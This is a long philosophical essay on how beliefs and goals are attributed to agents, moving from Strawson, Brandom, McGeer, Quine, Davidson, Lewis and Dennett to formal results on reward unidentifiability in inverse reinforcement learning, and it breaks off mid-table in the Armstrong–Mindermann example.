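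On Shea's definition, Swampman has no task functions when he first appears. But if he burns his hand on the stove and learns to avoid it, or eats lunch and so survives until dinner, his behaviour starts to acquire them, and some of his brain states can then represent stoves and lunch. This greatly reduces the conflict with ordinary opinion, since he would lack beliefs for hours or days instead of for life. The conflict with Dennett remains, because attributing beliefs and desires to Swampman would predict his behaviour just as well before he acquired task functions as afterwards.

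## Agency as a standing that people give one another

Some philosophers think being an agent is more like owing money or being married than like having a certain mass. If a man owes his sister fifty pounds, he owes it because he borrowed it from her and people in their society treat borrowing as creating a duty to repay. Nobody could discover the debt by examining his body. On this view, an agent is someone whom others can hold answerable for what she says and does. Its defenders trace beliefs to a person's dealings with other people, rather than to a history of selection, as in teleosemantics. Some of them also disagree with Dennett about why people are so predictable.

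### Resentment and reasons

Much of this view goes back to "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), an essay by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but normally you will resent it only in the second case. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show us. We take the participant attitude to a person when we are open to such feelings towards him, and the objective attitude when we see him as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid.

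Some excuses, such as "he didn't see your hand", show only that there was no ill will. Others are reasons to suspend the participant attitude. In a study guide to the essay, the Open University divides these into cases where a normally responsible person is temporarily not fully responsible and cases where someone is not fully responsible because of who or how he is, as with a child or an addict. Strawson thought that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can fight him or even negotiate with him, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him.

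One can take the objective attitude and the intentional stance at the same time. A confidence trickster may accurately predict his victim from her beliefs and desires while regarding her only as something to manipulate. Dennett recognised this difference in "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), which argues that being a person depends partly on the attitude that others take to you and on your ability to return it, but does not make this a condition of having beliefs.

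Strawson wrote about moral responsibility, and he did not claim that people have beliefs because others hold them answerable. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, reports wide agreement that Strawson's account of the participant attitude is at best incomplete, even as an account of responsibility.

The step from responsibility to belief comes from Wilfrid Sellars. In the 1956 essay in which he suggested that folk psychology is a theory, he also argued that saying someone knows something places her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than simply describing her. A person who tells you that a room is at 20 degrees owes you an answer if you ask why she thinks so, but there is no point in asking a thermometer, however reliable it is.

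### Brandom's scorekeepers

The American philosopher Robert Brandom turned this idea into a detailed theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, a person who asserts something takes on a commitment, which they may or may not be entitled to.

Suppose Tom tells Ana that the train to Leeds leaves at six. He is then also committed to the claim that it leaves before seven, whether or not he has thought about that, and he cannot also be entitled to say that it leaves at eight. If Ana asks how he knows, he has to give a reason, such as having read the timetable, or take the claim back. If she accepts the claim, she may repeat it to Ben and refer him to Tom if he asks for evidence. Ana keeps track of Tom's commitments and entitlements, as a scorekeeper does in a game, and Tom keeps track of hers.

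For Brandom, a claim's meaning depends on what it commits a speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out. A parrot could learn to squawk "that's red" at red things as reliably as a child, but it wouldn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green", so it wouldn't be making a claim.

Two scorekeepers can report the same commitment differently. Suppose Tom believes that the train to Leeds leaves at six, and Ana knows that it is the last train tonight. She can say that Tom believes of the last train that it leaves at six, even if Tom thinks there is another at nine. This report is useful to her if she wants to get home, but to predict whether Tom will hurry, she has to work out what follows from what Tom himself accepts.

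Brandom's scorekeeper also differs from Dennett's predictor in how he responds when people fail to act on what they say. If Tom says that the train leaves at six, wants to catch it, and strolls out of the house at half past six, the predictor has reason to think that Tom didn't believe what he said. The scorekeeper can still hold Tom to the commitment and tell him that he is being foolish. Commitments therefore help to predict behaviour only to the extent that people honour them.

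### Standards and postures

In "Pattern and Being" (1993), John Haugeland connected this kind of thinking to Dennett's real patterns. He argued that recognising a pattern requires some standard that separates recognising it from merely seeming to. In chess, his favourite example, a bottle top can serve as a rook because a rook is defined by how it may move in a game whose players insist on the rules. If a rook seems to jump over a pawn, a player must conclude that she has misperceived the move, that somebody has broken the rules, or that they are not playing chess.

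Haugeland distinguished the skill of recognising things within a domain, such as rooks and checks in chess, from the skill of telling whether what happens accords with the domain's standards. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* calls this an advance on many naturalistic theories, but objects that the unequal status of the two skills leaves Haugeland with a "quasi-conventionalist account of our relation to the world". People who set the standards might then find only what they have already decided to count. Haugeland can answer that setting a standard does not make the world meet it. Scientists may require their measurements to agree and find that they never do. They then have to change their methods or give up the standard.

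For people, this means that an interpreter who sees someone as an agent must care whether that person makes sense, and the person must care too. Dennett's chess computer would not qualify, because it makes legal moves without caring whether anyone breaks the rules. Haugeland thus requires much more than a pattern that makes prediction easier.

Quill Kukla drew a different lesson from Dennett in "Embodied Stances" (2018). Rouse (2020), in *Stance and Being*, describes Kukla's stances as "embodied coping strategies", more like a boxer's stance than a set of assumptions. Taking the intentional stance towards a friend would then include watching her face, waiting for her to finish speaking and being ready to answer. Kukla also denies that there is a "meta-stance" outside all the others from which a philosopher could explain or rank them. If so, nobody can say from a neutral position that atoms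 are real and beliefs are only convenient. Rouse accepts this but thinks people can still compare and assess stances, which they must be able to do if a navigator's stance is to count as better than an astrologer's.

### Training people to be predictable

Dennett argues that the intentional stance works mainly because evolution designed people to be roughly rational. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, gives a different explanation, which she calls the regulative view. On this view, people learn to think and act in ways that others in their community can understand, and they correct one another when they fail.

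She compares this to learning chess. A beginner learns to control her own play by the game's rules and strategies, and so becomes able to see what other players are trying to do. If her opponent does something nonsensical, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, and they work out who it was. She doesn't try to find unknown rules that he is following. Folk psychology has many more rules than chess, covering what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do in light of both, as well as local matters such as when to look someone in the eye.

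This explains some behavior that would be puzzling if people were only trying to predict each other. When a man claims to hold one belief and acts on another, someone who only wanted to predict him would revise her opinion of what he believes, but people get angry and call him a hypocrite. McGeer gives a similar account of why we usually take someone's word about her own mind. A woman who says she intends to give up smoking is making up her mind, not reporting an observation of herself, and she can make her words true by living up to them.

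Tadeusz Zawidzki calls the shaping of minds to be more alike "mindshaping". *What Is Mindshaping?* (Zawidzki, 2026) starts from the fact that any action depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires. For example, the same object may frighten one person and leave another indifferent because they know different things about it. Any finite amount of behaviour is therefore compatible with infinitely many sets of thoughts. Zawidzki thinks that no standard theory of how people read minds explains how they choose among these sets.

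Suppose that what a woman does next depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about what she believes and wants. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. If upbringing has made seventeen of these facts the same for everyone around her, a neighbour who shares that upbringing has only 2³, or eight, combinations to consider. A visitor from elsewhere may not know which seventeen are shared. According to Zawidzki, imitation, teaching, the enforcement of norms and the stories people tell about themselves make people alike in this way from birth onwards.

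Shared biology must also play a part, since nobody needs training to dislike being burned. Zawidzki's argument is stronger for beliefs that are far removed from any particular action. *Mindshaping* (Huebner, 2013), a review of Zawidzki's book of the same name, gives beliefs about democracy, racial equality and urban gentrification as examples.

### The evidence

Children copy more than they need to. The psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick, including some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the steps could be seen to be useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, while the children kept copying them. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and it would lead children to adopt their group's customs without seeing the point of them.

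Children also enforce rules on others. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds simple games. A puppet then joined in and made a mistake. The children protested or corrected the puppet more often than when it did the same thing in a setting where it was not a mistake. The three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

These experiments support the claim that people readily absorb and police local norms, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* lists three conditions that mindshaping must meet to play the part Zawidzki gives it: it must shape minds and not just behaviour, it must be independent of mindreading, and it must make mindreading possible. Opening a box and playing a game are behaviour, so these results do not by themselves show that minds were shaped.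 A child may also copy the useless steps because she thinks the adult meant to do them, which would already be mindreading. A more direct test would compare how well people predict those who have been through the same training and those who have not.

McGeer offers two comparisons of roughly this kind. People have more trouble understanding members of very different cultures, and people without autism find autistic people as hard to understand as autistic people find them. She thinks the second fact is hard to explain if folk psychology is a device for detecting mental states, because people who have the device should be able to use it on anyone. But many of her opponents think we predict others by imagining ourselves in their position. That method would work badly in both directions between people with very different minds, whether or not training caused the difference.

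### Animals, infants and the first agents

A squirrel that runs up a tree to escape a dog seems to be acting, although nobody holds it answerable. McGeer, borrowing from Dennett, replies that any flexible creature that survives must more or less believe what its evidence supports and do what serves its needs, so we can predict it from the intentional stance. But the squirrel only complies with the norms of rationality, whereas a person can also state them, argue about them and use them to correct herself. Brandom similarly allows that we can interpret animals as having beliefs, but thinks these beliefs depend on interpreters like us in a way that our own do not.

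McGeer's reply is sensible, but in making it she concedes that one can be an agent in Dennett's sense without any social standing. Brandom's is harder to accept, because squirrels were escaping from predators long before there was anyone to interpret them. The line between people and other animals may also be less sharp than either suggests. Huebner points out that groups of primates enforce hierarchies that govern feeding, grooming and mating, which he sees as largely continuous with what people do to each other. *Mindshaping in nonhuman great apes* accordingly treats comparative research on the great apes as especially important for the hypothesis.

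Infants are agents of a similar kind. They reach for things well before they can be held responsible for what they do. They also seem to notice goals very early. In studies Zawidzki cites, they expect boxes, hands and teddy bears to pursue goals by efficient means.

A deeper problem is that holding someone answerable is something agents do. If agents exist only because other agents give them that standing, it is hard to see how there could have been a first one. Zawidzki calls a version of this the main challenge to his hypothesis, because people would seem to need reliable mindreading before they could shape each other to meet their expectations.

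Brandom discusses a community whose members must show a leaf from a certain tree to enter a certain hut, and who beat anyone who tries to enter without one. An observer could describe the beatings without mentioning obligations. But Brandom does not think obligations reduce to such regularities, since the people who give the beatings can be mistaken about when one is appropriate. He prefers to say that members of a community give one another their standing at the same time, so nobody has to have it first.

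Mutual recognition can explain how a group came to have commitments and entitlements without assuming that any member already had them. The explanation works only if the members could already notice what others were doing and try to change it. Similarly, two people can marry each other without either having been married before, but both must already be able to consent.

Zawidzki offers an explanation of where these abilities came from. Expecting an animal or a person to take the shortest way to a goal requires no theory of beliefs. Creatures with such expectations could train each other crudely. This would make them more alike and so easier to predict, which would allow better training. Huebner proposes a similar sequence but puts language and some kind of culture before sophisticated mindshaping. He also objects to Zawidzki's claim that cooperation lasted because cooperative groups outcompeted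 others (group selection). Both accounts avoid the regress, but they begin with creatures that already pursue goals and so are agents of a simpler sort.

### People whom nobody recognises

An enslaved man may have owners who refuse to treat him as someone with reasons worth hearing. He is still plainly acting when he plans an escape, saves food and waits for a moonless night. His owners know this, since they post guards where they expect him to run.

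A defender of the social view could answer that a standing can persist when somebody ignores it, just as a debt still exists if the debtor denies it and the lender has forgotten it. The enslaved man also has a standing among his fellow slaves, who make promises to him and complain if he breaks his own. But suppose he has no companions and no institution recognises him. We would naturally say that his owners ought to recognise him because of what he can already do, which makes his abilities more basic than their recognition.

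McGeer's theory can accommodate this. She requires a responsible agent to have a minimum ability to follow norms and a disposition to learn from other people's corrections. The man may have both even if nobody now reasons with him. He probably acquired them from other people, as he did his language, but he does not lose them when those people are gone. On this version, other people's treatment of someone helps explain how he became a responsible agent and remains a good one, but it is not what makes him one at each moment.

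The comparison with debt therefore holds for commitments. Whether Tom has promised to meet Ana depends on shared practices, and no prediction of his movements could replace those practices. The comparison fails for wanting, planning and trying, because people can do these without anyone's permission.

### Whether a pattern that people make is less real

Even if people are predictable only because they train each other, their beliefs could still be real. Money exists because of what people think and do, but it still affects whether someone can buy food. Westfall's *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who says social structures are "as real as anything—but they are made". People can also be wrong about the things their social practices create. Those practices settle what counts as a genuine banknote, but everyone in a shop can mistake a counterfeit for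 a genuine note.

Westfall uses Ron Mallon's work on race and gender to explain how a label can create a pattern. People share a conception of a role, and everyone knows that they share it. They then treat those in the role differently, and those people adjust until they have more in common than before. Westfall thinks the same happens with beliefs and desires when people reward each other for acting as believers should. He adds that this could be true whatever the brain is like, so Fodor, Dennett and Churchland could each accept it. Money is similar in that a society can make it out of metal, paper or computer records.

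A pattern made in this way is fully real by Dennett's compression test, because the origin of a regularity doesn't affect whether it passes. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because of a convention, and we can still reliably predict which side they will drive on.

Even astrology could pass this test to a small extent. Westfall remarks that people act on their star signs, and those whose friends call them "a classic libra" may come to behave like one. If enough of them did, an astrologer could win some bets about how Libras behave at parties. He would still lose bets on the weather, and he would start losing the bets about Libras if people stopped reading horoscopes.

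## Whether two interpretations can fit one person equally well

Zawidzki thinks a shared upbringing helps people choose among the many sets of beliefs and desires that fit someone's behaviour, but there might not always be a right one. In 1960 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that two incompatible translations of a language could both fit everything its speakers would ever say, without either being wrong. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. Davidson and Dennett extended the idea to what people believe and want, but they disagreed about how much it matters.

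### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine imagines a linguist studying an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations. If the speaker agrees only when a rabbit is in view, the linguist has probably translated the whole sentence correctly.

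It is less clear whether the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but he would first have to translate the native expression for "is the same as". If he translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker's answers will fit the view that gavagais are stages. He can offset a change in the translation of one word by changing the translation of others.

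Quine later explained that his main point, which the rabbit did not illustrate, was a stronger claim about whole sentences that have little connection with what a speaker can see, such as those of theoretical physics. He thought that two translation manuals could translate such a sentence into two English sentences, one true and one false. His argument for this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls the argument "from above", starts from the view that rival physical theories could fit every possible observation. If so, a linguist who had correctly translated all of a foreign physicist's observation reports might still be free to attribute any of those theories to the physicist.

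Quine thinks translation faces more than the ordinary uncertainty of science, because two translators could agree on all the physical facts, including those about the speaker's nerves, and still disagree about what the speaker means. He concludes that there would be no fact about which translator is right. This conclusion depends on his view that there is no more to meaning than what translators could work out from people's dispositions to speak, which Fodor rejects.

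Nobody has produced two complete rival translation manuals for a real language, which would require translating it twice from scratch. The philosopher Gerald Massey devised an artificial example, in which the rival manual swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treats every statement as a denial. If a woman says "It's cold and it's wet", then under the rival manual she is denying that it is either not cold or not wet. Quine thought it gratuitous to treat statements as denials. She also seems to hold the same opinion about the weather under both manuals, so the example may show only that there are two ways of reporting it.

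### Solving for belief and meaning together

Suppose a woman points at a whale and says, "That's a big fish." She may use "fish" as we do and be wrong about whales, or she may use it for anything that swims in the sea and be right. We need to know what her words mean to find out what she believes, and vice versa.

Davidson's radical interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker believes nor what her words mean. He knows which sentences she holds true and in what circumstances, and he works out her beliefs and meanings together. To do this, he assumes that she is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly consistent. Davidson calls this the principle of charity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls its two parts correspondence and coherence.

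The interpreter needs charity to work out what the woman means. If he allowed her to be wrong about almost everything, almost any meanings would fit her words, and he would have no reason to think she was talking about whales. He can still attribute particular mistakes to her. If she adds that whales breathe through gills, it is simpler to conclude that she is wrong about whales than to find new meanings for "breathe" and "gills".

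### Lewis's constraints

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more information. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his brain works, what has happened to him and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis is not asking how anyone could discover Karl's beliefs in practice. He wants to know how far the physical facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means, and he assumes that nothing else could settle it. He proposes six constraints on a correct interpretation:

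- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants roughly what we would if we had had his evidence and training.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** He and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity:** A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
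- **Manifestation:** He is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has some reason for secrecy or deception.
- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Rationalization alone leaves a lot open. Suppose carrying an umbrella would cause Karl 1 unit of nuisance and keep him completely dry. Taking it is worthwhile if the probability he gives to rain, multiplied by how much he would mind getting wet, is more than 1. If he takes it, he may think rain has a probability of 0.9 and mind getting wet by 2 units (0.9 × 2 = 1.8), or he may think it has a probability of 0.1 and mind by 20 units (0.1 × 20 = 2). Theorems generalise this point about goals and behaviour. If Karl has just heard a forecast of heavy rain, charity favours the first interpretation.

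According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis added another constraint in the early 1980s: one interpretation can be better than another because it assigns more natural referents to words, even if both fit the speaker's usage. If any collection of things counts as a property, then properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well", as Lewis puts it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*. Being a tiger is a more natural property than being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance. A child who has used the word "tiger" only for tigers could mean either, but on this view he means tigers. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes the orthodox account of how Lewis used naturalness.

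Naturalness is a plausible way to exclude bizarre interpretations, but we cannot use it to choose between two interpretations that both attribute ordinary beliefs and desires, like those in Dennett's dispute with Davidson.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

Davidson accepts Quine's thesis but thinks it is almost trivial. He compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Air at 0 degrees Celsius is also at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and we can convert either reading into the other. The existence of two scales doesn't show that temperature isn't real. Similarly, Davidson says, we can use different sentences of our own to describe the same thoughts in someone else.

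Dennett thinks this analogy is flawed because two interpretations of the same person can lead to different predictions. He imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella by attributing a large set of beliefs and desires to her, including the belief that she should bring her queen out early at chess. The two sets are similar overall, but on Brown's interpretation Ella will decide to kill herself, and on Jones's she will not.

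Brown and Jones make many other predictions about Ella. Often both are right, and sometimes both are wrong. When they disagree, each is sometimes right. Both expect some mistakes and treat them as noise. Dennett argues that if neither can find a pattern in these results that would help him improve, there may be no further fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs.

If Ella does kill herself, Dennett thinks Jones can treat his failure to predict it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Her suicide needn't mean that Brown understood her and Jones didn't, though that is the natural conclusion. But Dennett doesn't think every interpretation can survive this way. An interpretation is wrong if someone can defend it only by saying that Ella mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then has to invent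 a fantasy to explain why.

### Whether the tie can last

Suppose that Brown and Jones each make 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 90 and are right on 85 of those. They disagree on the other ten, and each is right on five. Each has made 90 correct predictions in total.

It would be a coincidence if the two interpretations stayed exactly level as the predictions accumulated, but a small difference could be very hard to detect. If Brown were right in 52 per cent of the disagreements, it would take about 2,400 disagreements to distinguish his advantage from chance by the usual statistical standard. At ten disagreements per hundred predictions, that is 24,000 predictions. The interpretations could therefore seem equally good throughout Ella's life even if Brown's were slightly better. There would still be a fact about which was better, although nobody would know it.

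A tie could last longer if Jones's interpretation is simpler and Brown's is more accurate, as in their bets on the dots. No amount of data would show which to prefer. This kind of tie gives Dennett a better argument than an exact tie does.

Another problem is that if nothing predicts which of the two interpreters will be right when they disagree, a third person who listened to both could do better than either. She could bet only when they agreed and win 85 times out of 90, or about 94 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, she would give even odds. They disagree about Ella's suicide, so she would interpret Ella as not having made up her mind.

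Dennett could answer that this third person has to do twice the work, and that combining two coherent sets of beliefs may not produce a coherent set. Both points are fair, but if the third person's interpretation is coherent, the example is better evidence that Ella has no settled intention than that she has two equally real and conflicting sets of beliefs.

Information about other people might also break the tie. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. Lewis says the state still means this in a defective calculator where it plays a different role. Similarly, he would interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for Karl's kind. If Brown's way of interpreting worked better than Jones's for people in general, this would favour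 Brown's interpretation of Ella. But Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind someone belongs to for this purpose, and that different choices of kind may give conflicting answers.

### Evidence from the brain

Dennett grants that events in Ella's brain and body just before she acts would strongly support Brown's prediction, and that someone with sufficiently detailed information might have predicted those events much earlier. But he says that anyone who uses such information has dropped from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. Brown and Jones had both chosen to ignore such details in order to predict quickly.

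This is a reasonable defence of Jones as a predictor, but it doesn't show that evidence from the brain is irrelevant to what Ella intended. Lewis lets his interpreter use all the facts about Karl's brain. He wants to exclude only principles about belief and desire that go beyond common sense, "on pain of changing the subject". It is common sense that people who intend to do something prepare for it and may change their plans if their reasons disappear.

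Suppose recordings showed that, for weeks, a state of Ella's brain had been leading her to put her affairs in order, and that this state would have ceased if her troubles had ended. The recordings would then support Brown's interpretation, and they would still be evidence about what Ella intended. If they showed instead that the impulse arose at the last moment, Brown would have won his bet without being right about what she had intended before then.

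Evidence from the brain might not always show which interpretation is right, though. Quine compares people who share a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, whose twigs and branches are arranged differently inside. Someone who finds a state in Ella's brain still has to work out what it means from its causes and effects, and two interpretations might fit those equally well. Fodor would expect to find a sentence of Mentalese that determines which one is correct. Dennett accepts that this sort of indeterminacy remains possible only if Fodor is wrong about why folk psychology works.

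### Rare or common

In 1981 Dennett thought radically different, equally good interpretations were important in theory but "practically negligible" for human beings. He cites McCarthy's comparison with breaking codes, in which a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to replace each letter of the alphabet with another, yet by a standard estimate about 28 letters of coded English leave only one readable message. A lifetime of behaviour provides much more data. But a coded message has an original text, and the estimate assumes the message contains no errors. Quine denies that people's words have anything like an original text behind them, and Brown and Jones both treat some of Ella's behaviour as error.

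If indeterminacy is rare, beliefs are rather like baldness. There is usually, but not always, an answer to whether someone is bald. Dennett thinks that some cases of self-deception are like this, and that it is an objective fact when and why they have no answer. Lewis suggests two ways of talking about such cases. We could attribute only what all the best interpretations agree on, or everything that any of them attributes. The first seems better for Ella, since the second would attribute to her both an intention to kill herself and an intention to go on living.

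If indeterminacy is common, Dennett has a more serious problem. He defines belief by the most predictive interpretation, and often no single interpretation would be the most predictive. People would still be predictable, but there might often be no fact about whether a defendant meant to kill someone or only to frighten him. A court would have to choose an interpretation, and its verdict could depend on the choice. That would be a reason to look for something more definite in the brain, as Fodor does, or to consider replacing the concept of belief with something better, as Churchland does.

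People usually agree about what those around them believe, but this may not show that indeterminacy is rare. Quine expected translators to agree in practice because they assume that other people think as they do. Agreement between interpreters who started from very different assumptions would be better evidence.

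## What can be proved about inferring goals from behaviour

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that different goals can lead to exactly the same behaviour, a counterpart of Quine's thesis. Many of them want to build machines that learn people's goals from their behaviour. How much such a machine could learn depends on its assumptions about how people turn goals into actions.

In the usual model, an agent takes an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a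 reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from a policy.

In most of these theorems the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Brown and Jones knew much less about Ella. If even this observer can't work out the reward, more data of the same kind won't help.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats a point made by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formally introduced the problem in 2000, that infinitely many rewards may fit any policy in a given environment. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

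Requiring the agent's policy to be better than the alternatives would exclude this answer. It would still allow a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, which is just as uninformative.

Either reward is enough for someone who only wants to list what the agent does now. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) cite the economist Robert Lucas to explain why others need more. People change their habits when regulations change, so to predict the effect of a new regulation, an economist has to know people's goals, not just their present habits.

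### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 1999 Ng, Russell and a co-author described potential shaping, a way of changing a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as follows. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for states in which everything has ended. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

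R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a woman can walk from home to a café through a park or through a market. Each route takes two steps, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and her only reward is 10 for reaching the café, so both routes are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the park has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0. She gains 9 by entering the park and loses 10 by leaving it, so the route through the park is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (10 − 10) = 9. If she stayed in the park, she would lose 1 at every step.

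Under the original reward, the woman wants only coffee. Under the new one, she is delighted to reach the park, slightly bored once there, and sorry to leave. She would make the same choices under either, because the added terms cancel out over any complete course of action.

The two rewards would imply different preferences if the woman became more impatient. With γ at 0.5, she would value both routes at 5 if she only wants coffee, but if she likes arriving in the park, she would value the park route at 9 and the market route at 5. This counts against a reply Davidson could make, that the two rewards are two ways of measuring the same desires, like Fahrenheit and Celsius.

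Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose a man prefers a lake, where he catches a fish on half his visits, to a river that is always worth 4 to him. He may go to the lake for the fish, so that a visit with a catch is worth 10 to him and one without is worth 0. Or he may go for the quiet, and the values are reversed. Either way, the lake is worth 5 on average. If someone then stocks the lake so that he catches a fish on nine visits out of ten, its average value will rise to 9 if he likes fish but fall to 1 if he likes quiet, in which case he will go to the river instead.

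Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour in one environment may assign any average reward to actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment. This makes precise Rohin Shah's worry that an interpretation may predict well in every situation so far and fail in a new one.

Imperfect choices can be more informative than perfect ones. A perfect agent who slightly prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, and so does one who greatly prefers it. In a common model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, the odds of taking tea are e^(βd) to 1, where d is how much more the tea is worth to the agent and β measures how reliably the agent takes the better option. If β is 1, the agent takes tea about 73 per cent of the time when d is 1 and about 88 per cent when d is 2. An observer who knows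 β can therefore work out the size of the preference from how often the agent takes coffee. According to Skalse and colleagues, the only ambiguities left for such an agent are potential shaping and the kind that arises from chance.

This works only if the observer already knows β. An agent with half the β and twice the reward would make the same choices equally often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, adds that an observer has to assume what options people had and what they knew. An observer who leaves something out may mistake a false belief or a closed road for a preference.

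### Identifying the reward by assuming more

Cao and colleagues study an agent that chooses somewhat at random, because it receives a bonus for varying its actions. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choices. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, then every reward f that fits the policy π has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state and the sum is over all of them. The function v is how much the agent values being in each state, taking the future into account. The policy places no restriction on v. With ten states and four actions there are forty rewards to find, but the policy supplies only thirty independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The ten missing numbers are the ten values of v.

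An observer can infer a reward by watching two agents that share it but have different discount rates, or by watching agents in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects. Cao and colleagues prove that either comparison normally determines the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

The observer has to know λ, the discount rates and how both environments work, and the agents must choose exactly as the model describes. Rewards also must not depend on where an action leads. If they could, changing the environment would not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping makes no difference to an agent's choices in any environment with the same discount rate.

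The assumption that both agents have the same reward is particularly hard to justify for people. Nobody can change a person's discount rate at will. A researcher who instead compares a patient person with an impatient one has to assume that they want the same things, which is part of what the researcher is trying to find out.

Recent work uses other assumptions:

- *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assumes that rewards depend only on the state. They are then identifiable up to a constant if the environment excludes every potential that would turn one such reward into another.
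- *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the true reward has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) picks out one reward by a normalisation, a convention that fixes some of the numbers in advance. If the model of how the agent chooses is wrong, this reward may not be the agent's own.
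- *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof from 2022 that an observer can learn a reward that will work in new environments without identifying it completely. The environments he learns from must differ enough that their transition probabilities are linearly independent.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit imposed by potential shaping to much more general sets of states and actions, so the limit applies beyond small examples.

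*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player whose reward is a weighted sum of d features and who chooses noisily. If the player has d or fewer actions, one fixed situation does not give enough equations to find the weights. The paper therefore looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one. This aim fits Dennett's view that attributing goals is justified when it predicts behaviour well.

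*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that every method of inferring a reward from behaviour needs a model of how people's preferences lead to behaviour, and that no simple model is completely right. It investigates how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes seriously wrong too.

### The man who regrets his cake

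In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is. They describe the agent by a planner-reward pair (p, R). The planner p is a rule, rational or not, that turns any reward into a policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls this rule a behavioural model. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

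With no restriction on the planner, any reward fits any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the policy doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a man takes cake whenever someone offers it and always says afterwards that he regrets it. The table gives four planner-reward pairs that fit this behaviour.

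| Planner | Reward | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking cake, 1 for saying he regrets it, 0 for anything else | To eat cake and complain about it |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking cake, −1 for saying he regrets it, 0 for anything else | To do neither, but he always does the opposite of what he wants |
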